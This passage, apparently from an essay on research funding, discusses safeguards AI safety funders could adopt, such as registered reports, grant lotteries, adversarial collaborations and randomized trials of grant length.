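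| Argument and single cases | Independent evaluators, planned closure, adversarial collaboration, criticism prizes, dissent channels, rotation | Nobody knows what would have happened without them |

A field that can't wait for better evidence should start with measures that are cheap, quick and easy to reverse. Funding to cover the months after a failed project qualifies, as do registered reports if reviewers can approve a study plan within weeks. Registered reports would suit AI safety experiments in particular, because reviewers could ask for a missing control condition before anyone runs the study.

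A small lottery would also be practical, but AI safety would need a stricter initial check than the humanities do, because some of its projects could do harm. Reviewers could reject proposals for being dangerous or incompetent, but not for resting on an unpopular theory. Anonymous review, which several lottery schemes use, is harder to arrange. Some New Zealand applicants said that in a small country a topic can reveal who wrote the proposal, and the same is true in a field of about a thousand people.

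Full adversarial collaborations and five-year appointments suit disputes that will still matter when the results arrive. A conservation charity can plan on that timescale, but an AI safety funder who expects superhuman systems within two or three years can't. A funder who thinks those systems may arrive later should still pay for some slow work.

Before inviting criticism, a funder could write down which of its grants are open to change and what evidence would change them. This takes almost no effort and would let outsiders check afterwards whether the criticism had any effect.

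Funders could also test safeguards as they adopt them. A funder with 60 applicants of similar quality could choose 30 at random for three-year grants and give the rest one-year grants, then compare how far each group moved from familiar topics. The New Zealand study suggests that 60 people would be enough to detect only a large difference. To detect a smaller one, several funders would need to use the same design and combine their results. They would also have to agree on how to measure success before they knew whose grantees had done better.
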